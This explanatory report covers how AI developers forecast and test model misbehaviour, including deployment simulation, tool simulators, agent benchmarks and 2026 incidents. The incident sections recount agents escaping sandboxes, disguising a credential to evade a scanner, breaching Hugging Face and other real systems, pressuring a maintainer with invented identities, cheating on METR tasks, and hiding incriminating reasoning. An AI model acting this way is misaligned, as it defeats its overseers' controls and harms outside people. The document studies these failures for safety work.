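Researchers preregister a study by posting their predictions and methods in a dated public record before they see the results, so they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues date their first registration for GPT-5.4 to 6 March 2026 and say it preceded the release. The model's system card is dated 5 March, a discrepancy that time zones might explain. The measurement window ran from seven to 21 days after release.

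The team then made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after the release. It left the categories, the window, the hypotheses and the scoring unchanged. According to the study, nobody on the team looked at the production results used for validation until the next day.

A check revealed two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. An error in the code had made the hard-prompt forecasts worse. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a very poor forecast in that category when it was a good one. The table shows p-values for the simulation's advantage over each rival, where a smaller number means stronger evidence.

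| Stage | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to assign each category's difference to one method or the other, and 24 of them (4.7%) favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

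They deserve credit for publishing all three stages, including corrections that hurt their own method. The revised forecasts were fair tests in that nobody could have fitted them to the validation data, but they came too late to inform the release. The March forecasts, which existed around that time, showed no significant advantage over either rival. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the amendment.

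### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, the browser trick that arrived with GPT-5.1, is the only problem the method has discovered and also the one it forecast least accurately. The researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that it would have caught the problem before release. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2. The forecast implied a drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

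A forecast can go wrong because users of the new model start different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own users, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The conversations then match, so any remaining gap from the production rate comes from the environment. The full error is the product of the two parts:

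r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4→5.2)].

The first bracket measures the environment, and the second measures the conversations. If one is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel, and a forecast can look perfect by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is encouraging because it suggests an engineering fault rather than a flaw in the method, but a new set of forecasts is needed to confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and reported that its estimates sometimes had "significant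 biases".

Unexpected events are one way a simulation can differ from real use. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, a commenter says that tool errors, or a file edited since the model last read it, can prompt a model to remark that it may be in a test. The commenter suggests that this is why simulations without simulated tools contain fewer such remarks.

Changes in conversations seem to matter less for the largest errors, but their effect is harder to remove. Rates vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of it. Some of the changes the forecasts had to predict may therefore have had little to do with the new model. The researchers now think they should have used the most recent conversations.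 Their GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out.

Replaying more recent conversations does not solve the problem when a release changes what people do with the product. If a new model can manage a user's calendar and its predecessor could not, past conversations will contain few requests to do so. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such changes.

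### How rare a new misbehaviour can an audit find?

The 20 categories cover only misbehaviour that someone has already described. The team also preregistered a prediction that no unknown kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than 2.9 per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4's production traffic.

The threshold follows from the sample size. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

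The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit would notice ten examples among 700,000, which nobody has measured. The evidence that the audit is sensitive is that it retrospectively discovered calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers call this evidence limited. The threshold for detecting new misbehaviour is also about six times higher than OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages for measuring known kinds, which a grader is told to look for.

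### WildChat and researchers without private logs

OpenAI has the conversations, the unreleased model and the production rates, while outsiders usually have none of them. Williams and colleagues tested how far public data can make up for this by using WildChat, a collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users had agreed to let their conversations be published in exchange for free access. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and graded the replies.

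Forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations were two or three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. For most categories, the forecast was within a factor of three of the production rate. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This accuracy would support a claim that a misbehaviour occurs tens of times per 100,000 turns rather than thousands, but not a claim that a new model has improved by 20%.

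Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. OpenAI's graders use it to judge deception, such as whether a model knew that a statement was false. Without the reasoning, the average WildChat error in the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is also a record of ChatGPT use, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies. It contains no long, tool-heavy agent work. Outsiders could still use it to compare several companies' models on the same conversations, which is difficult with private logs. They would need production figures from each company to check whether the resulting rates are right, and Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to compare their own estimated rates with production figures.

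No one outside OpenAI seems to have published a test of the forecasts yet. A full replication would need either another developer with its own traffic or access to OpenAI's traffic.

### Later releases and hidden reasoning

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its first public forecast, a pilot in the GPT-5.4 system card, estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The measured rate was 63.4, and the study's revised forecast of 36.5 was further from it than the pilot's. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 turns. These figures describe the model alone, without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI also forecast more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5, but suspected that its software for removing personal details had caused false alarms. If that software changes a name or date in a conversation,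 the model's reply may look fabricated when it is not.

OpenAI has since extended the method to coding agents, using simulated tools. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that milder flags were almost exactly as common as before. It argues that OpenAI may have trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. Parts of this case are speculative by the post's own account, and the simulation cannot show whether it is right because it counts misbehaviour but does not identify the cause.

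A more serious problem for the method is that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the model has more control over what it writes there than Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the deployment simulation study, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend, according to the news site Transformer. Graders can recognise harassment or extremism from the reply alone, but they rely on the reasoning to detect deception. If a model stops writing down that it is lying, graders will flag fewer lies in both the simulation and production, so the forecast would still match the measurement even though both were too low.

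## How are agents tested on tasks that need tools?

A replayed conversation needs only one new reply, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and each result affects what it does next. Suppose an agent runs a failing invoice test and gets an error about a missing database connection. It may then look for a password, which it might not have done if the test had reported a wrong total. Testers must supply these results. Live systems would provide the most accurate ones, but they are too risky to use with an untested agent.

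Evaluators have three main ways around this dilemma. They can have a language model imitate the tools, run real software in a closed container, or give the test read-only access to real services.

### Imitated tools, containers and read-only access

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2024, is an early example of testing agents with imitated tools. The evaluator describes a tool, such as an email account or a payment system, and a language model imitates it by reading each of the agent's calls and writing a plausible result. Evaluators can therefore test an agent on payments without building a payment system or risking any money. But the language model may write results that the real tool wouldn't return, such as listing a file that the agent deleted three steps earlier or approving a payment that a real bank would block.

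Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands in containers, which are closed-off environments with their own files and programs. The commands really run, so nobody has to guess their results, but the environment can be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists the pass rates before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged across all the agents tested. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and from 5% to 69.2% on another, so the faults had caused most of the earlier failures. On a typesetting task, the rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A broken build had left that task's checking program without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired program rejects.

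A container also holds only what the evaluator puts into it, which can include a company's code but not the outside services that the code depends on or the colleagues who answer questions. Read-only access to real services fills part of this gap. It stops an agent from changing records but not from leaking them. An agent that pastes a password into a search query has still sent it to the search company. Read-only access also can't show the consequences of the agent's actions. If the agent sends a simulated email, the real mailbox won't contain it, so the test needs a separate record of it.

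### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues combined all three approaches to extend deployment simulation to coding agents. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, and sampled evenly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. A new model takes over at the final turn of each session, and the language model that simulates its tools has four aids:

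- The original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and if the call is similar, it can adapt the result. It can also reproduce the dropped connections and service failures of the original session, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run self-contained commands for real.
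- A database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the beginning of a session and two possible endings, in random order, and pick the real one. GPT-5.4 had produced the real ending with real tools, and GPT-5.5 had produced the other with the simulator. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

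### What a score of 50% can show

A judge that cannot tell simulated endings from real ones will pick the simulated ending half the time by guessing. This judge scored 49.5%, so on average it could not tell them apart. Any judge would score 50% on a perfect simulation, but a poor judge would also score 50% on a poor simulation, so a score near 50% does not show that the simulation is perfect.

The judge was the same model as the simulator, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The researchers tried to improve it by having AI agents rewrite the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, each time to beat the other. An experienced engineer or a stronger model might still notice more mistakes.

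An average of 50% can also hide differences that cancel out. For example, the simulated output might be too tidy in half of the sessions, and the judge always spots it. In the other half, the real output might contain an odd glitch that the judge always mistakes for a sign of simulation. The judge would then take the simulated output for the real one half the time overall, even though it reacted to a visible difference in every pair.

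More importantly, the judge assesses whether a result is plausible, but cannot check it against what the real tool would have returned. Suppose the agent's repair calls an outside tax service, and the simulator reports that the service accepted a request it would really have refused. The report looks ordinary, and the simulated agent finishes its work and stops. A real agent would have hit an error and tried something else, perhaps something it should not have done. Running commands on the actual code prevents many such mistakes, but only for commands that need nothing from outside. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. New misbehaviour may well involve such a path, so the simulation could be least accurate in the cases where a developer most needs it.

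A second check in the study is more relevant to forecasting because it compares rates of misbehaviour, which the developer wants to forecast and the judge's score does not measure. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools, and each kind of misbehaviour occurred at a similar rate to that in the real sessions. However, because both sets of sessions used the same model, the check provides less evidence about a new model that uses its tools differently.

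### Nubank's simulated customers

The bank Nubank has compared simulated results with live ones for a different kind of agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank screens new versions of the agents that answer customers' questions about their cards. A simulator called Snowglobe simulates both the customers and the results of the agent's tool calls. It keeps those results consistent, so a card's status does not change between two queries unless the agent has acted on the card. Two co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

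The researchers first checked whether simulation could be used to tell good versions of the agent from bad ones. For each of four versions that had served real customers, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. A language model graded them all on the same five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The simulated scores had the best and worst versions in the right places but the middle two in reverse order. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74 across the four versions.

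The study calls this correlation high, but it is based on only four versions, and a random ranking of four would do at least as well one time in six. The simulated scores also differed noticeably from the real ones. For the worst version, the simulated failure score was 0.556 and the real one was 0.437, so the simulation was better at ranking versions than at estimating how often they fail.

The choice of simulator greatly affected the results. The team also built a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played both the customer and the tools from plain instructions, and this one ranked the best version last. Without the real conversations for comparison, the bank would have had no good way to know which simulator to trust.

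Seven specialists at the bank then tried to sort 100 conversations into real and simulated. They saw the dialogue but not the tool calls, and got 77 right. The simulated customers wrote too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. A simulation can therefore rank versions roughly correctly even if it looks wrong to an expert, and a realistic-looking simulation can still give inaccurate results.

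Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor agent. The version it chose transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first draft. In a live test, some customers got the older agent and others got the new one. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent, and its net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction, was 36.69 points higher. The drafts that failed in simulation were never tested with customers, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better than the chosen version.

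For a later model change, the team screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration it selected had information-retrieval failures in 35.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team reduced these failures by rewriting the prompt. In the live test that followed, the share of sessions completed without human assistance rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. This is better evidence for the value of screening than the overall correlation, because the simulation exposed a specific fault that the team could work on before any customer encountered it.

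But both live measures concern service, and a satisfied customer may not notice that an agent has broken a rule. The simulation also stops when the agent calls a tool. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't test delays, lasting changes to records or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. For example, a real ordering system might order a new card and then time out, leading the agent to order a second. Testers would not see this error with a simulated system that always replies at once.

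### What counts as success

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and calls tools that change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would leave. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice agents, credits τ-bench with introducing this kind of grading, which ignores what the agent claims to have done.

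Later versions are harder. In τ²-bench (2025), the customer also has tools and may, for example, have to change a setting on their own phone. According to *DuplexWorld*, success on a single attempt falls by 18 to 25 points when agents have to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves. In τ³-Banking, a 2026 successor, agents resolve realistic banking requests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, with the next two models within a point.

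One weakness of grading by final state as a safety measure is that an agent may pass without doing anything. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites a finding that some of the original τ-bench tasks required no change to the database and did not check the agent's reply, so an idle agent passed them. An idle agent would also have a perfect record on any test that only counts harmful actions, so such tests need to report how much useful work the agent did.

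The other weakness is that an agent can do harm without changing the final state. If a coding agent reads the customer database and then correctly repairs the invoice test, it leaves the same files as an agent that never opened the database. To catch this, the evaluator has to grade the agent's actions, usually with a language model that reads the trajectory. *VitaBench* (2025), a test of everyday consumer tasks, reports that its grader judges about 95% of tasks correctly.

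That accuracy is adequate for a success rate near 50%, but not for rare violations. If 1% of runs contain a violation and the grader misjudges 5% of runs with violations and 5% of runs without them, it flags 5.9% of runs, and only about one flag in six is correct. Exact rules avoid this problem when an evaluator can write them.

Two other tests from 2024 cover people who try to make an agent misbehave. In AgentHarm, a malicious user asks the agent for help with harmful tasks that take several steps. The test scores whether the agent refuses and, if it complies, how much of the task it completes. In AgentDojo, the user is honest, but an attacker has hidden instructions in the data the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward a confidential file. This attack is called prompt injection. AgentDojo measures both whether the agent obeys the attacker and whether it finishes the user's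 task, because an agent could avoid the attack by ignoring every email but would then fail at tasks that require reading them.

Prepared attacks like these show how an agent copes with attackers who do not adapt. An agent that does well on them could still fail against skilled people with time to try other methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test of safeguards should match the resources of a real adversary. It cites work on GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts found one way past the model's safeguards that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built their own harness to apply it throughout long agent sessions.

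### Harm that nobody requested

Agents can also attack systems when no one has asked them to. The Institute reported rates of this behavior in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The entire environment was simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous hacking activity, were off.

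This seems to conflict with OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because the two tests used different mixes of situations. OpenAI sampled ordinary coding work, where an agent may seldom have an opportunity or a reason to attack anything, while the Institute built a situation that provided one. Converting the Institute's 29.2% into a rate for real work would require knowing how often agents encounter such situations and how many attacks the classifiers would stop.

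Even so, the Institute's result is more worrying than OpenAI's is reassuring. A rare attack on an outside system can still do great damage, and a company that gives an agent new kinds of work may unknowingly make the dangerous situation more common. The main doubt is about realism, since Astra may have attacked because it recognised the simulation, where nothing was at stake.

### Success on every attempt

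An agent that handles refunds correctly nine times out of ten would fail a great many customers. τ-bench therefore also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as

pass^k = P(all k runs succeed).

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which exceeds 99.99% for the same agent and eight attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not an agent that changes customers' records, because the agent's failed attempts take effect too.

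An evaluator who has run a task n times, with c successes, can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs are all successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of the tasks' separate values, so agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because a company can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

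Current agents are between these extremes. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in product settings and gives credit only if they make exactly the right changes. Its best performer, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.79%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.62% of tasks and all three times on 58.82%. GPT-5.5's figures were 82.97% and 57.59%. If every task had been equally hard for Kimi-K3, its rates would have been about 98% and 40%, so its failures are partly concentrated in certain tasks. But it had mixed results on 28.8% of tasks, and on those a single trial would have been a poor guide to the next.

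Agents that look nearly interchangeable on one measure can also differ widely on the other. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) describes results from another test, APIFlow-Bench, in which agents' scores for succeeding on all five attempts spanned 44 points, while their scores for the best of five attempts spanned only 7.

Repeating a task under identical conditions leaves out much of what makes real work unpredictable. *ReliabilityBench* also varies the input and deliberately introduces tool faults. OpenAI observed that unexpected tool failures often set off misbehaviour, so these faults matter for safety as well as reliability. However, pass^k counts all failures equally, whether an agent stops to ask for help or deletes the wrong record, so a safety evaluation has to count dangerous failures separately.

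### How to count an agent that cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how strongly a scoring rule can affect a result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the kind used for ability,

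P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β the steepness of the curve and h the horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Results on long tasks have a strong influence on h for a capable model, since it completes nearly all the short ones.

In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

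METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations.

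None of the three rules for scoring a run in which the model cheats measures ability well. Cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so counting the run as a success credits it with an ability it hasn't shown, and counting it as a failure may underrate it. Discarding the run removes the tasks on which the model cheated most often, which are unlikely to be typical. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

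The same problem had affected an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for it was about 13 hours, and that this fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking. A headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts such successes.

Scoring cheating as a failed task hides a result that is important for judging safety. A model that cannot solve a problem gets the same mark as one that breaks into the answer file, although the second poses a much greater risk to a company. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting separate rates for completed tasks, honest failures and rule-breaking. The rate of rule-breaking depends on the test's design as well as the model. METR believes that the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

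### Why the harness has to match

A harness can also change an agent's ability. GPT-5.5 performs better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (practice networks for hacking exercises) when the harness uses compaction, which keeps the important parts of a long session available to the model. In a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. Tokens are the units of text a model processes. If a developer tested with the smaller budget but sold a product with the larger one, customers would receive a more capable agent than the one tested.

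OpenAI advises outside evaluators to choose a harness based on the claim they are testing. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant and use the same harness or a standard set of harnesses. To test safeguards, they need the harness a capable attacker would build.

To support claims about how a product will behave, tests need to use the product's own harness. OpenAI partly addresses this by asking evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, the interface users are likely to rely on, rather than testing only through a stripped-down connection to the model. The guidance explicitly leaves open how to test for misalignment or other propensities.

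A matching harness is, if anything, more important when testing propensities. A weak harness generally makes a model look less able than it is, so evaluators know the direction of the error, but with propensities the error can go either way. An agent with a short memory may give up before it finds a stray password, and so look safer than the product will be. An agent whose harness lacks the product's approval step may look more dangerous. Adding "do not stop until the test passes" to the instructions could make an agent more willing to cut corners while barely changing its ability. According to OpenAI's guidance, a harness that supports longer work may also change which unintended behaviours evaluators have to watch for.

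Published rankings often combine the effects of the model and the harness, the software around it. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in 2026 with 74 tasks, lists every model together with its harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.4% in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 scores 33.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The difference is less than half a task, and it could come from either the models or the harnesses. Sometimes the harness is clearly responsible. In December 2025, a Princeton University leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one set of results after its maintainers discovered that the harness contained examples from the test.

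After testing a product, developers revise its instructions, connect new tools and relax permissions, and each change creates a system that nobody has tested in exactly that form. METR faced a small version of this problem when it enlarged its set of tasks and moved them to new software. It announced the change and retested models with the new set-up, so that readers would not mistake a change in measurement for a difference between models.

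## What has real work shown that tests had missed?

An evaluator can copy a product's harness exactly and still not reproduce the work people do with it. In a test, repairing the invoice program might take an agent twenty minutes, with one paragraph of instructions and only fake passwords. At the company, the same agent might work through the night with credentials for real accounts, which it needs for the job. The engineer has told it to report only in the team's chat, but the guidelines stored with the code include an instruction for contributors to publish their changes. During the night the test server fails, and the nearest working copy contains other people's invoices. Ordinary work creates these conditions, which give the agent opportunities and reasons to do things that nobody agreed to.

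Developers find out about such behaviour through staged internal deployments and through accidents. In a staged deployment, a developer lets some of its staff use a new model, partly to learn from watching what it does, and keeps the means to withdraw it. In an accident, a barrier the developer relied on fails, and investigators have to work out afterwards what the agents did. Developers and evaluators have published detailed accounts of one staged deployment and three accidents from 2026. All three accidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they show how agents behave when they reach live systems, which may differ from how agents behave at work.

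### A long-running model at OpenAI

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

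One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. It had been told to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which entries are submitted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but after an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

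In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to retrieve them. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and carried on. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured these behaviours. Previous models stopped when they hit a barrier and returned to the user, so there was little persistence to observe. The approval system judged one action at a time, so it could miss a forbidden plan whose steps each looked acceptable. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

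Task length matters partly because a longer task gives a blocked agent more chances to get round a barrier. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding (an invented figure). In a test with time for 20 attempts, the agent will get through about 2% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, it will get through about 86% of the time, even if it learns nothing from its failures. A half-hour test of the speedrun model would have ended before the model got out.

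OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. "Low severity" fairly describes the outcome, but it is little help in judging the model's propensity to misbehave, since only the timeout prevented the damage.

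OpenAI then restored limited access. The case is good evidence that a monitored, reversible deployment can expose failures that tests missed. It is weaker evidence that only real work can expose them, because the speedrun was an internal evaluation. Longer tests might have found some of the same problems.

### Three tests that reached real systems

All three accidents began with evaluators asking agents to break into practice systems. The evaluators ran the agents without some of the safeguards used in public products, to measure the most the models could do.

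OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

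The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how ExploitGym would score them. They could already produce the answers, but had concluded from a public paper that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Like the speedrun, this suggests that it is dangerous for an agent to be blocked on a task and have plenty of time, which can easily happen in ordinary work. The first message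 between agents, on 12 May, came from an agent in training that needed a file it could not reach.

That message was one of several early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed opportunities. The breach is evidence about the company as well as its models, because OpenAI had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the attack and had not understood its significance.

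OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

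Three different models were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
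- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it worked out the truth, though later than Anthropic would have wanted. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. The incidents also show that a model's belief that it is being tested can lead to real harm as well as distorted results. If containment fails, the model may attack real people's systems because it thinks they are simulated and sees no harm in doing so.

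The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise to compare a new practice network with an existing one. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

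AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so the case is evidence that deception can arise as a by-product of attempting a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

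The time from the first known intrusion or unsanctioned action to its discovery ranged from three days to about three months.

| Incident | First known activity | Discovery | Disclosure | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | Alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
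| AISI, 122 runs | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | Alert about unusual outgoing data |

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. By contrast, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

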